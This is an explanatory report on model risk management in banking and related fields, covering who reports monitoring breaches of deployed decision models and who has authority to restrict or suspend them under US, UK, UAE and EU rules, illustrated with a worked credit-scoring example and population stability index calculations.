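# Who may halt a deployed automated decision model: reporting accountability and stop authority in model risk management

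## Who does what around a deployed model

An automated decision model is a quantitative method that turns data about a case into an estimate, a score or a decision, which an organisation then acts on, often before anyone has looked at the case. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, insurers to sort claims, hospitals to trigger alerts about patients, and public agencies to help decide who receives a benefit. A model that worked well in testing can go wrong later because the applicants or the economy change, or because a supplier alters its data format. Organisations therefore monitor the models they have put into use ("deployed") against limits set beforehand. When a model crosses a limit, somebody has to report it and somebody has to decide whether the model keeps running. These are often different people, and the model can keep deciding cases while the matter is passed from one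 to the other.

Suppose a bank's credit model scores 400 loan applicants a day, and the bank automatically refuses everyone in the lowest score band. That band normally holds 30% of applicants, or 120 a day, but it grows to 50%, or 200 a day. The bank cannot tell why from the number alone. A downturn may have brought weaker applicants, in which case the model is working correctly. Or the income field on the application form may have stopped filling in properly, so that people with good salaries appear to have low incomes. Suppose also that 72 of the 80 extra refusals each day are sound, and the other 8 later prove wrong because the applicants met the bank's own standards for a loan. Those eight are only 2% of the day's applicants, and nobody can identify them at the time, but each further day of use adds about eight more. Harm that grows with every further decision a model makes is called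 live harm, and it is the reason the speed of a stop matters.

### Model risk management and its origins

Model risk management is the set of policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to limit the harm from models that are wrong or that its staff misuse. Much of the vocabulary comes from US bank supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997 and on validating models in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued much broader guidance on how banks build, use, check and govern models. Bankers still call the whole text SR 11-7, the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the text in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance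 on Model Risk Management* (2024) is a later posting of that version.

According to the 2011 text, model risk has two causes. The first is an error in the model, anywhere from its design to its input data, as with the broken income field. The second is the use of a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. If the invented bank began scoring students with a model built on data from salaried workers, it could wrongly refuse them even if the model made no calculation errors.

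On April 17, 2026, the three supervisors replaced the 2011 text (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is shorter and looser. The supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They ask for clear roles but no longer list what each role involves. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, notes that banks had built much of their validation and documentation around the old one. The 2011 descriptions of who does what are therefore still worth knowing.

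Britain has kept more of the detail in its guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. The principles cover UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. In the month that the US agencies loosened their guidance, the PRA made one small amendment to the introduction of its own and did not change the principles.

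### What counts as a model

All of this applies only to a system that counts as a "model", and regulators define that term differently. In 2011 the US agencies counted any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They described three components: one that takes in data and assumptions, one that processes them, and one that turns the result into something a business can use. In the invented bank these are the application data, the scoring formula, and the step that places each score in a band.

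The 2026 definition is narrower. A model now has to be "complex", and mathematical theory alone no longer qualifies a method. The agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Deterministic processes follow fixed steps and always give the same output for the same input. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Other kinds of machine learning are still covered. The PRA, by contrast, includes methods whose output is qualitative. It also asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of its principles to complex rules that fall outside the definition but materially affect business decisions.

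The invented bank's credit score is a model under all of these definitions. Suppose the bank instead refused people using a checklist that a manager had written from experience, with rules such as a minimum time in the job and a maximum number of credit cards. A change in the applicants could push refusals from 120 to 200 just as easily, and some would be just as wrong. The 2026 US guidance would probably not cover the checklist, but the British principles might if the rules were complex enough. A fair objection to defining models by technique is that the difference doesn't matter to the refused applicant.

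The OCC has since taken a similar view of AI. In November 2026 it issued a framework for its examiners on what it calls "super intelligence", a term for AI taken from an executive order. The OCC (2026) grades risk by the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight. Its example is a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits, and it creates no new requirements for banks. None of these texts applies to a hospital or a benefits agency, where similar jobs may exist under other names or not at all.

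### The people around the model

The model owner is the person in the business accountable for a model's use and performance. In the invented bank, this is the head of consumer lending. The PRA holds owners accountable for ensuring that the model is monitored against board-approved limits, appropriately validated, and accurately recorded in the bank's model inventory. Developers build and test the model and outline the tests the bank will later use to monitor it. Users, here the loan officers, work with the model's output. They are accountable for using the model only for its intended purpose and for taking its known weaknesses into account.

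A validator is a specialist, independent of the developers and the owner, who judges whether a model is fit for its use. The 2011 text generally called for validators who were not responsible for building or using the model and had no stake in the verdict. The PRA wants validators to have enough standing to take concerns to the board or its committees. But validators make recommendations to whoever approves models, and may have no power to turn off a model they think is unsound. The United States now puts less emphasis on independence. Under the 2026 guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", a change that Orrick singled out as notable.

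The control function is the staff who set and enforce limits on models. Under the FDIC version of the 2011 text, they were supposed to measure risk, manage validation, and report problems to senior managers and business users with a plan for correcting them. They were also supposed to have authority to restrict a model's use. These staff usually work under the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of the bank's risk management. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, expects that officer to lead an independent function with direct access to the board. According to the BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary of the committee's standards, the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, so a head of lending who dislikes the officer's view of a lending model cannot simply have the officer removed.

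Many organisations also have a model risk committee, a standing group that approves models and decides on serious problems with them. Neither the 2011 text nor the British principles require one, since both allow a bank to give the relevant powers to individuals, committees or a mix of the two. The invented bank's committee meets on a fixed calendar, and any ruling it makes between meetings is called an out-of-cycle decision.

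The board of directors has ultimate responsibility, sets how much model risk the bank will accept, and delegates the daily work to senior managers. The PRA also requires each firm to name at least one senior manager who is accountable for the whole framework. Owners, developers and users are still responsible for individual models, so the executive who answers for model risk at a British bank can be a different person from the one who answers for a malfunctioning model.

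Internal audit checks whether all these people do what the bank's policies require. Auditors look at whether validation happened on time, whether the inventory is complete, and whether the process for setting and watching limits works, but they do not revalidate the credit model. They report their findings to the board.

A common way to arrange these roles is in "three lines". CRI's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* summarises the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, maintains:

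- The first line is management and operations, which own risks and handle them day to day. The head of consumer lending and the loan officers belong here.
- The second line consists of specialists in risk, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. It includes the control function and usually the validators.
- The third line is internal audit, which gives an independent opinion on the other two.

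Bank supervisors call the same scheme the "three lines of defence", the phrase in the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks*. The labels can mislead, because the revised scheme in IIA (2020) places risk and compliance staff with the first line, among management and operational leaders, and keeps full independence for audit. Chartered IIA's *New lines*, from the IIA's British affiliate, explains that the lines describe roles and relationships rather than boxes on an organisation chart, and that auditors who take on management duties can no longer give independent assurance about them. An internal auditor who switched off the credit model would be making a management decision, and someone else would then have to audit it. That leaves the power to stop a model with the first two lines, or with a committee or executive above them.

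### Reporting a problem and stopping a model

A monitoring threshold is a limit set in advance on some measure of a model's behaviour, and crossing it is a breach. If a bank sets a threshold of 40% for the share of applicants in the lowest band, for example, a rise to 50% is a breach. Reporting accountability means being answerable for making sure that someone measures the breach and tells the right people, even if someone else does the measuring. At this bank, an analyst runs the figures, but the head of consumer lending has to answer if they never reach the control function.

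Stop authority is the recognised power to suspend a model or restrict its use without anyone else's consent. A head of consumer lending who needs a committee's agreement to suspend the credit model does not have it, even if the committee nearly always agrees. Neither does an engineer who can disconnect the scoring server but has no permission to do so. An executive may also have the power on paper but no working means of using it. The OCC's examiner framework covers both permission and practical means. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a person who supervises a running AI system has "authority and practical ability to intervene".

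One person can hold both reporting accountability and stop authority. When different people hold them, the person accountable for reporting escalates a problem by passing it to someone with more power to act on it. Stopping a model can be partial or complete, so an organisation can also split stop authority itself, for instance by letting the control function restrict a model while only the committee may suspend it.

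The mildest response is an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output while the model stays in use. The invented bank could add the same number of points to every score, enough to bring the lowest band back to 30% of applicants and refusals back to 120 a day. But this would not change the ranking of applicants, so those whom the broken income field had pushed to the very bottom would still be refused. The PRA treats repeated overlays for the same weakness as a possible sign that the model's design is flawed.

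A restriction is a partial stop. The bank might bar the model from one product or one group of customers, or it might let the model keep accepting people while loan officers review everyone in the lowest band. Staff would then review 200 cases a day rather than 400. They would catch some of the eight wrong refusals, but the other 192 people in the band would wait longer for an answer.

Suspension takes the model out of use temporarily. A fallback, which may be an older model, a set of simple rules, or staff, then makes the decisions for all 400 applicants. The fallback also makes mistakes, so suspension reduces harm only if those mistakes are fewer or less serious than the ones it prevents. When 8 of the 80 extra refusals are wrong, that is not obvious in advance, and a cautious manager could reasonably hesitate.

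Retiring a model removes it from use permanently. The PRA expects firms to keep retired models in the inventory, partly because knowing why a model was dropped can help improve the next one, and a retired model may still serve as a benchmark for its successor. If a bank suspends a model instead, it must later decide whether and when to turn it back on.

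## How a monitoring breach is measured and reported

Before anyone can restrict or suspend a model, someone has to notice that it has gone wrong, or that the people it scores have changed. At the invented bank, an analyst collects recent applications on each test date, calculates the measures that the developers chose and compares them with the limits. If a measure exceeds its limit, the analyst looks for a cause, writes an explanation and sends the report to a fixed list of people. Any of these steps can add weeks of delay without anyone breaking a rule.

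### The population stability index

The most widely used measure of change in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants in each score band today with the share when the developers built the model, and the analyst needs only the scores to calculate it. For each band, the analyst subtracts the original share from the current one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of current share over original share. The PSI is the sum over all bands:

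$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bands}} (\text{current} - \text{original}) \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{current}}{\text{original}}\right)$$

When the bank's developers built the model, 30% of applicants fell in the low band, 40% in the middle and 30% in the high band. Now the split is 50%, 40% and 10%. The low band contributes 0.20 × ln(0.50/0.30), or about 0.10. The middle band's share hasn't changed, so it contributes nothing. The high band contributes −0.20 × ln(0.10/0.30), or about 0.22. The total is 0.32.

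By convention that is an alarm. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the convention to a 1994 text by Lewis, who also named the index. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model. Banks often colour such ranges green, amber and red. The invented bank therefore has an amber limit at 0.10 and a red limit at 0.25. Here is how those limits would treat some other shifts in its applicants:

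| Low / middle / high band | Automatic refusals a day | PSI | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% (original) | 120 | 0 | green |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 160 | 0.07 | green |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 200 | 0.24 | amber |
| 50% / 40% / 10% (now) | 200 | 0.32 | red |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 40 | 0.32 | red |

Two of the rows have 200 refusals a day but different colours, only because the extra people in the low band came from the middle in one and from the top in the other. In the bottom row, applicants have improved and refusals have dropped to 40, yet the PSI is the same as when the bank was actually in trouble. GARP, an association of risk professionals, explains that every band's contribution is zero or positive, so movements in opposite directions never cancel. A manager who sees only "0.32, red" therefore can't tell whether the bank is refusing far more people or far fewer.

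In the second row, the lowest band is exactly at the bank's 40% limit, while the PSI is still green. For this bank, simply counting the applicants who fall in the lowest band, the outcome that hurts them, gives an earlier warning than the PSI, the industry's standard index.

Critics have mostly objected to the PSI thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues call them arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to a particular size of shift or to the sample size. They simulated a million samples for each of several sample sizes. With 50 borrowers spread over ten equal bands and no real change, the PSI still reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples. With five bands the figure was 2%, and with 200 borrowers such false alarms almost disappeared.

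They also simulated a real but moderate shift, with a true index of 0.10. In samples of 500 the PSI almost never reached 0.25, which they count as a failure to detect the shift. This criticism is less convincing, because a larger sample brings the calculated index closer to its true value, and a true value of 0.10 shouldn't trip a limit of 0.25. A bank that thinks a shift of that size warrants a rebuild can lower the limit.

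Small samples can cause false alarms. The average PSI from chance alone is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. With three bands and 400 applicants, that is 0.005, so the bank can be sure that a day's figure of 0.32 reflects a real change in the scores. For a niche product with 20 applicants, the average from chance alone is about 0.10, and roughly a third of tests would be amber or red even when nothing was wrong.

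Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank should instead state beforehand how far any one band may move, say by five percentage points, and then set the limits with a formula that accounts for the sample size and the number of bands. One advantage is that a head of lending can judge whether a shift of five percentage points is acceptable, while few people outside the modelling team can judge a limit of 0.25.

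### Ranking power, calibration and approval rates

The PSI measures how much the mix of applicants has changed. To check whether the model still predicts well, the bank has to compare the model's scores with whether borrowers later repaid.

Ranking power is the model's ability to give people who repay higher scores than people who default. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Suppose 95 of 100 borrowers repay and 5 default. That makes 95 × 5 = 475 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. If the repayer had the higher score in 380 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.80. Random scores would give about 0.50 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Many banks quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1, or 0.60 here. Insurers also track the AUC, according to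 the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, which covers 93 companies that US state regulators questioned.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual rates. A model can rank borrowers well and still be poorly calibrated, because doubling every predicted risk would change neither their order nor the AUC. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100 new customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over 12 months. The bank expects five defaults and compares that with the actual count at the end of the year. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, there is about a one in eight chance of eight or more defaults, assuming borrowers default independently, so a count of eight is not strong evidence of poor calibration. In a recession,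 defaults tend to be correlated, which makes a high count even harder to interpret.

The ratio of approval rates between groups is a rough check on fairness. Suppose 200 of the day's 400 applicants are over 50 and 200 are younger, and everyone outside the lowest band counts as approved. If the model refuses 116 of the older group and 84 of the younger, the approval rates are 42% and 58%, and the ratio is 0.72. If the ratio used to be close to 1, something has changed for older applicants in particular. The analyst would still have to find out whether their finances had worsened or the model was treating them wrongly. The bank also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and for some characteristics it may not.

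### Limits and test dates

A bank should set its monitoring limits before a problem arises, because afterwards the people who depend on the model have a reason to argue for generous ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how banks there handle AI. The banks usually set their limits during development and validation. Some had added early-warning limits, and some had separate limits for retraining a model on newer data and for rebuilding it completely.

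In Britain, the PRA expects a bank's written policy to include the monitoring limits and criteria for deciding whether a breach calls for recalibration or redevelopment. Canada will have a similar expectation from May 2027, when a revised guideline takes effect for banks and insurers. According to *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025), by the law firm Torys, monitoring standards should then cover breach thresholds, contingency plans and procedures for escalating problems.

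Having two limits helps because a single limit may be so tight that staff learn to ignore its many false alarms, or so loose that the bank finds out about a problem late. An amber limit lets the analyst start asking questions early without announcing that the model has failed.

How often a bank tests its model matters as much as the limit it sets. Suppose the invented bank's model starts wrongly refusing eight people each working day, beginning the day after a test. The model would wrongly refuse about 1,000 people before the next test if the bank tests every six months, or about 500 if it tests quarterly.

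Quarterly tests could do worse than that if the analyst pools all the applications from a quarter. Suppose the trouble began at the start of the third month. Two-thirds of the pooled applications are normal, so the shares come out at about 37%, 40% and 23%, and the PSI is 0.03. The report is green even though the model is now refusing half of all applicants. The next test would produce a PSI of 0.32, four months after the trouble began and after about 670 wrong refusals. A weekly test of only that week's applications would have caught the problem almost at once, and 400 applicants a day would easily provide a big enough sample.

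The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for meetings with chief risk officers, reports that British firms often said monitoring frequency depends on a model's tier, a rating of its importance and complexity, but that their policies mostly didn't specify how often. The regulator thought firms were not monitoring AI models often enough. It said six months between checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself as new data arrives, since it can quickly move away from the version the validators checked. That worry is sensible, but six months would also be too long for the invented bank's model, which never changes.

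### What a breach does not prove

The bank can tell from a PSI of 0.32 that the mix of scores has changed, but not whether the scores are wrong. If a downturn has brought in weaker applicants, low scores are correct for most of them, and the model is working as its developers intended.

du Pisanie and colleagues list this among the limits of all such stability measures. Nobody can tell from the measure alone whether the population has really shifted or whether some input has become unreliable, and the measures they review don't show how much a change affects the predicted defaults. Their example of an unreliable input is a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's records for its own marketing. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry on file, and some of them look riskier, although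 nobody has become a worse borrower.

They then set such cases aside because they want to detect real changes in the population. Someone deciding whether to stop a model has roughly the opposite priorities. The model may still be right about each applicant after a real shift, but a change in how an input is recorded can make it refuse people who should have had a loan.

The analyst can narrow down the cause by making the same comparison for each input separately. In a downturn, incomes, debts and employment would probably worsen together over some weeks. A fault in the income field would more likely show up as a jump in a single input on a single day. Checking each input also helps because two inputs can shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. An analyst who watches only the average would then wrongly conclude that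 nothing had changed.

In the invented bank, the likeliest explanation is a real downturn combined with a partly broken income field, which together would produce the 72 sound extra refusals and 8 wrong ones a day. An analyst who found the downturn first might reasonably stop there. To catch the fault, someone would have to pull the files of refused applicants and compare what each person typed with what the model received. Only 8 of the 200 daily refusals, or 4%, are wrong, so a check of 25 files would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them. Checking about 75 files would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take a small team perhaps a few days, and someone would have to order the work.

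Detecting the fault from loan outcomes takes much longer. In the 12-month example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the bank can't compare predicted and actual defaults until the year is over. In that time the invented bank would wrongly refuse about 2,000 people. It could use missed first payments as an earlier but rougher sign. A worse problem is that people who never got a loan can't repay it or default on it, so the applicants harmed by the fault never enter the data for ranking power or calibration, the most direct tests of whether the model is right.

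The delay before an outcome is known depends on the type of decision. A hospital may find out within days whether a patient flagged by an alert got worse, but a benefits agency may learn about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals.

A breach report therefore doesn't settle whether to stop the model. Suspending it and waiting for proof can both harm applicants, and the red figure gives very little help in choosing between them. The analyst's judgement of the likelihood of a fault would help, as would an estimate of how quickly someone could check for one.

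### Who has to be told

Under the British principles, the owner is accountable for monitoring, but owners, users or developers may do the work, and validators consider whether it is adequate. But in its principle on the validation function, the PRA says that users, owners and validators share responsibility for ongoing monitoring. A bank can manage this inconsistency if it writes down who does what, as the PRA also expects. Otherwise, each group can plausibly believe that the job belongs to another.

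Under principle 4.4, firms should produce timely and accurate monitoring reports and have someone independent review them. Validators should also have incentives to escalate serious problems promptly (principle 2.4). The board also receives regular reports, which should include significant changes in model performance.

Under Principle 5.3, firms need an escalation process that makes owners, users, validation staff and senior management "promptly aware of a model exception". A footnote defines exceptions to include models that the bank uses without approval or outside their purpose, models whose results don't match actual outcomes, and models that the bank keeps using despite a "persistent breach" of their performance measures. On a literal reading, the invented bank's first red PSI might not qualify, because a single breach isn't persistent. In Principle 5.2, the PRA also tells firms to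 report inadequate performance to the same four groups, which partly fills the gap. But the PRA doesn't say how many breaches count as persistent or how many days "promptly" allows, so each bank has to decide for itself.

The United Arab Emirates has stricter rules on who receives the report. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Responsibility*, a section of its standards on models, lets a bank assign monitoring to its developers, its validators or an outside company. If the developers do it, the validators must review their reports. If an outside company does it, the bank must still understand the reports and act on them. The model oversight committee, which corresponds to the invented bank's model risk committee, must receive monitoring reports regularly and discuss every report that contains a breach. Internal auditors check that the reports are relevant, frequent enough and usable.

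A companion section, the Central Bank of the UAE's *Reporting and Decision-Making*, covers the report itself. It must:

- show each measure next to its limit, with past values, so that readers can judge how serious a breach is;
- explain what each measure means, in terms that committee members and auditors can follow;
- explain the significance of any breach.

Past values help explain a breach. A PSI of 0.32 after a year of readings near 0.02 suggests that something broke. The same figure after readings of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22 looks more like a gradual change in who applies for loans.

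Every report must go to both the developers and the validators as soon as it is produced, whichever team did the monitoring. At the invented bank, the developers therefore couldn't spend three weeks working on their explanation before the validators saw the number. If performance suddenly gets much worse, the two teams must discuss it promptly and, "if necessary", escalate it to the committee and the chief risk officer outside the normal schedule. The committee or the chief risk officer may then suspend the model.

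The fast route in the UAE depends on two specialist teams agreeing that a problem is serious, or at least on one of them insisting that it is. The two sections don't list the model owner as a recipient, so the head of consumer lending would presumably hear about the breach as a user of the model or from the committee. In Britain the owner is on the list from the start, but no equivalent rule requires that developers and validators both get each report as soon as it is ready. Neither regulator sets a deadline in days.

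The UAE's rule that the committee must discuss every breach also takes up more of the committee's time as the number of models grows. Large banks in one recent survey have 365 models on average. If each model had one measure with a 2% chance of a false breach at every quarterly test, the committee would have to discuss about seven false breaches each quarter. Real models have several measures each, so the number could easily be higher. The banks in the Singapore review mostly escalated problems according to how serious they were, which saves the committee's time but leaves someone below the committee to decide what counts as serious.

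### How firms monitor in practice

Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), the source of the 365-model figure, questioned 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between July and September 2025. Of these banks, 91% monitor at least some of their models, and the other 9% said they don't or gave no answer. Model owners do the monitoring at 30% of the banks and developers at another 30%, so at most of the banks the first people to see a breach are those who built the model or answer for it. More than a third said their software doesn't fully support monitoring or automated handling of models over their lifetime.

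Deloitte also found that a little over half of the banks it surveyed include quantitative limits in their risk appetite for models, which is the board's statement of how much model risk it will accept. This is limited evidence of how many banks set numerical limits on individual models, because a bank can have either kind of limit without the other.

There is less evidence about what happens after a breach, and it looks worse. Risk.net, a trade publication, studied 44 banks in 2026 for its series *Model Risk Benchmarking* and found strong validation before models go into use, but "ad hoc escalation of breaches, even at some large lenders". A separate Risk.net piece, *71% of banks automate escalation of appetite breaches*, reports that about seven in ten banks had systems that escalate breaches automatically based on preset triggers, while the rest relied on manual or improvised methods. That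 figure covers all breaches of risk appetite, including those unrelated to models, so it doesn't contradict the finding about ad hoc escalation. Automatic escalation also shows only that someone was notified of the breach.

Reporting to regulators seems to be a weak point in the United States. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026, in which 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where their bank was least prepared. The headline overstates the survey's findings, because respondents chose their bank's weakest area from a list, which doesn't show that the bank had no process in that area. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told the publication that the worst case was a drifting model that makes thousands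 of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, "invisible because nobody instrumented it". Something close to this would happen at the invented bank if it had never set a limit on the lowest band or calculated a PSI.

Hospitals appear to be further behind than banks. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among US hospitals that used machine learning in their patient records, 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after putting them into use in 2024. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. The hospital and bank surveys asked different questions, so the exact gap between them means little. Around four in ten of these hospitals did not report any monitoring after launch, and for them a breach would probably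 come to light only when a doctor or patient noticed something odd.

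## What regulators say about who may suspend a model

A breach report is of little use unless someone who receives it may act on it. Regulators have written in some detail about who should be told that a model is failing, but much less about who may switch it off. Most of this writing is guidance from financial supervisors, including those in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Singapore. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries. It classifies AI as "high-risk" if it scores people's creditworthiness, decides on public benefits, or prices life and health insurance.

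The Act puts duties on two kinds of organisation. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A provider develops one and puts it on the market, or into service, under its own name. If the invented bank were in the EU it would be both, because it built its own credit model. (This assumes that the model counts as AI under the Act, which is debatable for a simple scorecard.)

The texts with the most definite wording compare as follows:

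| Text | Who may act | After what | How fast | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Control staff may restrict use | Left to the bank | "Prompt" action by senior managers | Guidance, now withdrawn |
| US guidance, 2026 | Nobody named | Poor performance, as the bank's policy defines it | Not stated | Guidance, with no criticism for departing from it |
| British principles | Control function may restrict use, but nobody named for a breach | A significant breach | Not stated for restrictions | Supervisory expectation |
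| UAE standards | Committee and/or chief risk officer may suspend | A sudden, serious decline in performance | Prompt discussion, but not stated for suspension | Obligation to have the process |
| EU AI Act, deployers | The organisation must suspend | Reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or rights | "Without undue delay" | Law, with fines |
| EU AI Act, providers | The organisation must correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | "Immediately" | Law, with fines |

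### Who may stop a model

In 2011, American supervisors came closest to specifying who may suspend a model. They wrote, in guidance the FDIC later adopted, that control staff "should have the authority to restrict the use of models", and their overview lists the same authority as part of governance. At the invented bank, someone working under the chief risk officer could have relied on that sentence to send everyone in the lowest band to a loan officer, even if the head of consumer lending objected.

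The sentence was less precise than it looks, though. The agencies wrote "restrict", which may or may not have included suspending a model altogether, although barring a model from every product would have had the same effect. Since a committee could hold the control responsibilities, a bank could also have complied by giving the power to one that met four times a year. Nor did the agencies say whether control staff could restrict a model without its owner's consent. Staff who needed that consent would arguably have had "authority", but they could not have acted alone.

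Validators had a weaker power under the same text. They were supposed to have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and to escalate their findings, while the person they reported to needed enough stature to get problems fixed. The agencies suggested that a bank could demonstrate this influence with past cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. This check is sensible because a power that nobody has used in ten years may prove ineffective when first disputed, but a bank with very good models would also have few cases to show.

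The 2011 text did lean towards caution in one respect. Control staff could temporarily excuse a model from the usual validation only if other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the work, limited that power. The agencies attached no similar condition to restricting a model.

The FDIC and the other two supervisors replaced the guidance in April 2026, and the new version no longer explicitly gives anyone the authority to restrict a model. The closest remaining provision is "effective challenge", the agencies' term for critical review by objective experts. Those experts should have the knowledge and independence to criticize a model, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A generous reading of that phrase could include the authority to suspend a model, since suspension is a change.

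Influence is a weak basis for the authority to suspend a model. It is the ability to persuade, and if the head of consumer lending isn't persuaded, the model keeps running. In 2011 the agencies said influence came partly from "explicit authority", but they have since removed those words. They still want banks to identify the people responsible for key activities "from development through validation and ongoing monitoring", but don't mention suspension among them.

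The 2026 text still mentions limits on use in one case. A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete, and the agencies suggest that it then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The American guidance now has no equivalent suggestion for a model that goes wrong after years in use.

The agencies have not explained this omission. In the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC cites supervisory experience, industry feedback, advances in modelling technology and a wish to fit the guidance to each bank's size and risks. It doesn't discuss the authority to restrict models. The agencies may have dropped the sentence while shortening the section on roles, without deciding that control staff shouldn't have that authority.

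There is a reasonable case for leaving out the old sentence on stop authority. A bank knows its own staff better than a supervisor does, a small bank may have only one or two people in risk management, and the old wording was so vague that a bank had to write its own rule anyway. But a control officer could cite that sentence when arguing with the head of a profitable business, and an examiner could ask the bank to show who held the authority. The loss is probably modest in the short run, because many large banks wrote their policies around the 2011 text and the new one does not require them to remove the power. The risk is greater when banks next rewrite those policies, because someone will ask why the power is there.

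American supervisors now give more attention to stopping generative and agentic AI systems, which this guidance excludes, than to stopping the models it covers. The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI describes a human supervisor who can intervene, but the guidance that covers the invented bank's credit model describes no such supervisor.

Britain has kept something close to the old American idea. In paragraph 2.13 of its principles, the PRA links the effectiveness of a control function to its authority to restrict the use of models. Under Principle 5.2, firms "should consider" restrictions when a model has significantly breached its performance limits, but the PRA doesn't specify who at the firm decides. At the invented bank, the head of consumer lending could claim the decision as the model's owner, the control function could claim it under paragraph 2.13, and the committee could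 claim it because it approved the model. The bank could settle the matter with one line in its policy, but the PRA doesn't ask for one.

The UAE's central bank is clearer than either. It uses the word "suspend" and gives that power to the model oversight committee "and/or" the chief risk officer. The "and/or" leaves the bank to decide whether the officer can act alone. If so, the invented bank could turn off its credit model on the afternoon it learns of the problem. If the bank requires both to agree, neither has stop authority, and the model runs until the committee can meet. A bank that wants the officer to be able to act alone should say so in its policy.

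EU lawmakers instead gave the duty to the organisation. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The UAE's committee and chief risk officer, by contrast, can decline to use their power.

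The Act is less specific about which employee gives the order. The closest provision, Article 26(2), requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to build high-risk systems so that those people can bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". For a loan model, a safe state presumably means that applications wait for a person or go to a fallback, rather than being refused automatically.

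The Act requires overseers to have authority but lets the bank decide how much. A bank could therefore comply with all three articles on paper even if its overseer is a loan officer who can stop the model for a single application, or for the queue on one screen, while only the committee may take it out of use.

### What has to happen first

American supervisors have put repair first when a model keeps missing its limits. In 2011 they wrote that if outcomes "consistently" fell outside the bank's thresholds, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted". In 2026 they changed this to "may be warranted". In a separate passage on monitoring, the 2026 text lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected, depending on the bank's policy.

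None of these responses takes the model out of use. Adjustment and redevelopment take time, and the agencies don't say what should make the decisions in the meantime. If redeveloping the invented bank's model took six months and the old version stayed in use, the bank would wrongly refuse about 1,000 more people while its staff did what the guidance suggests. Under the 2011 text, the control staff could at least have used their authority to restrict the model during those months.

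The word "consistently" can add more delay. If the bank tests its model every quarter and counts three red results in a row as consistent, two more quarters would pass between the first red result and the third, with about 1,000 more wrong refusals. The agencies had good reason to want more than one bad result before a bank rebuilds a model, since rebuilding is expensive and a single result can be chance. But a bank that uses the same test to decide whether to restrict the model is applying a standard meant for a slower and more expensive decision.

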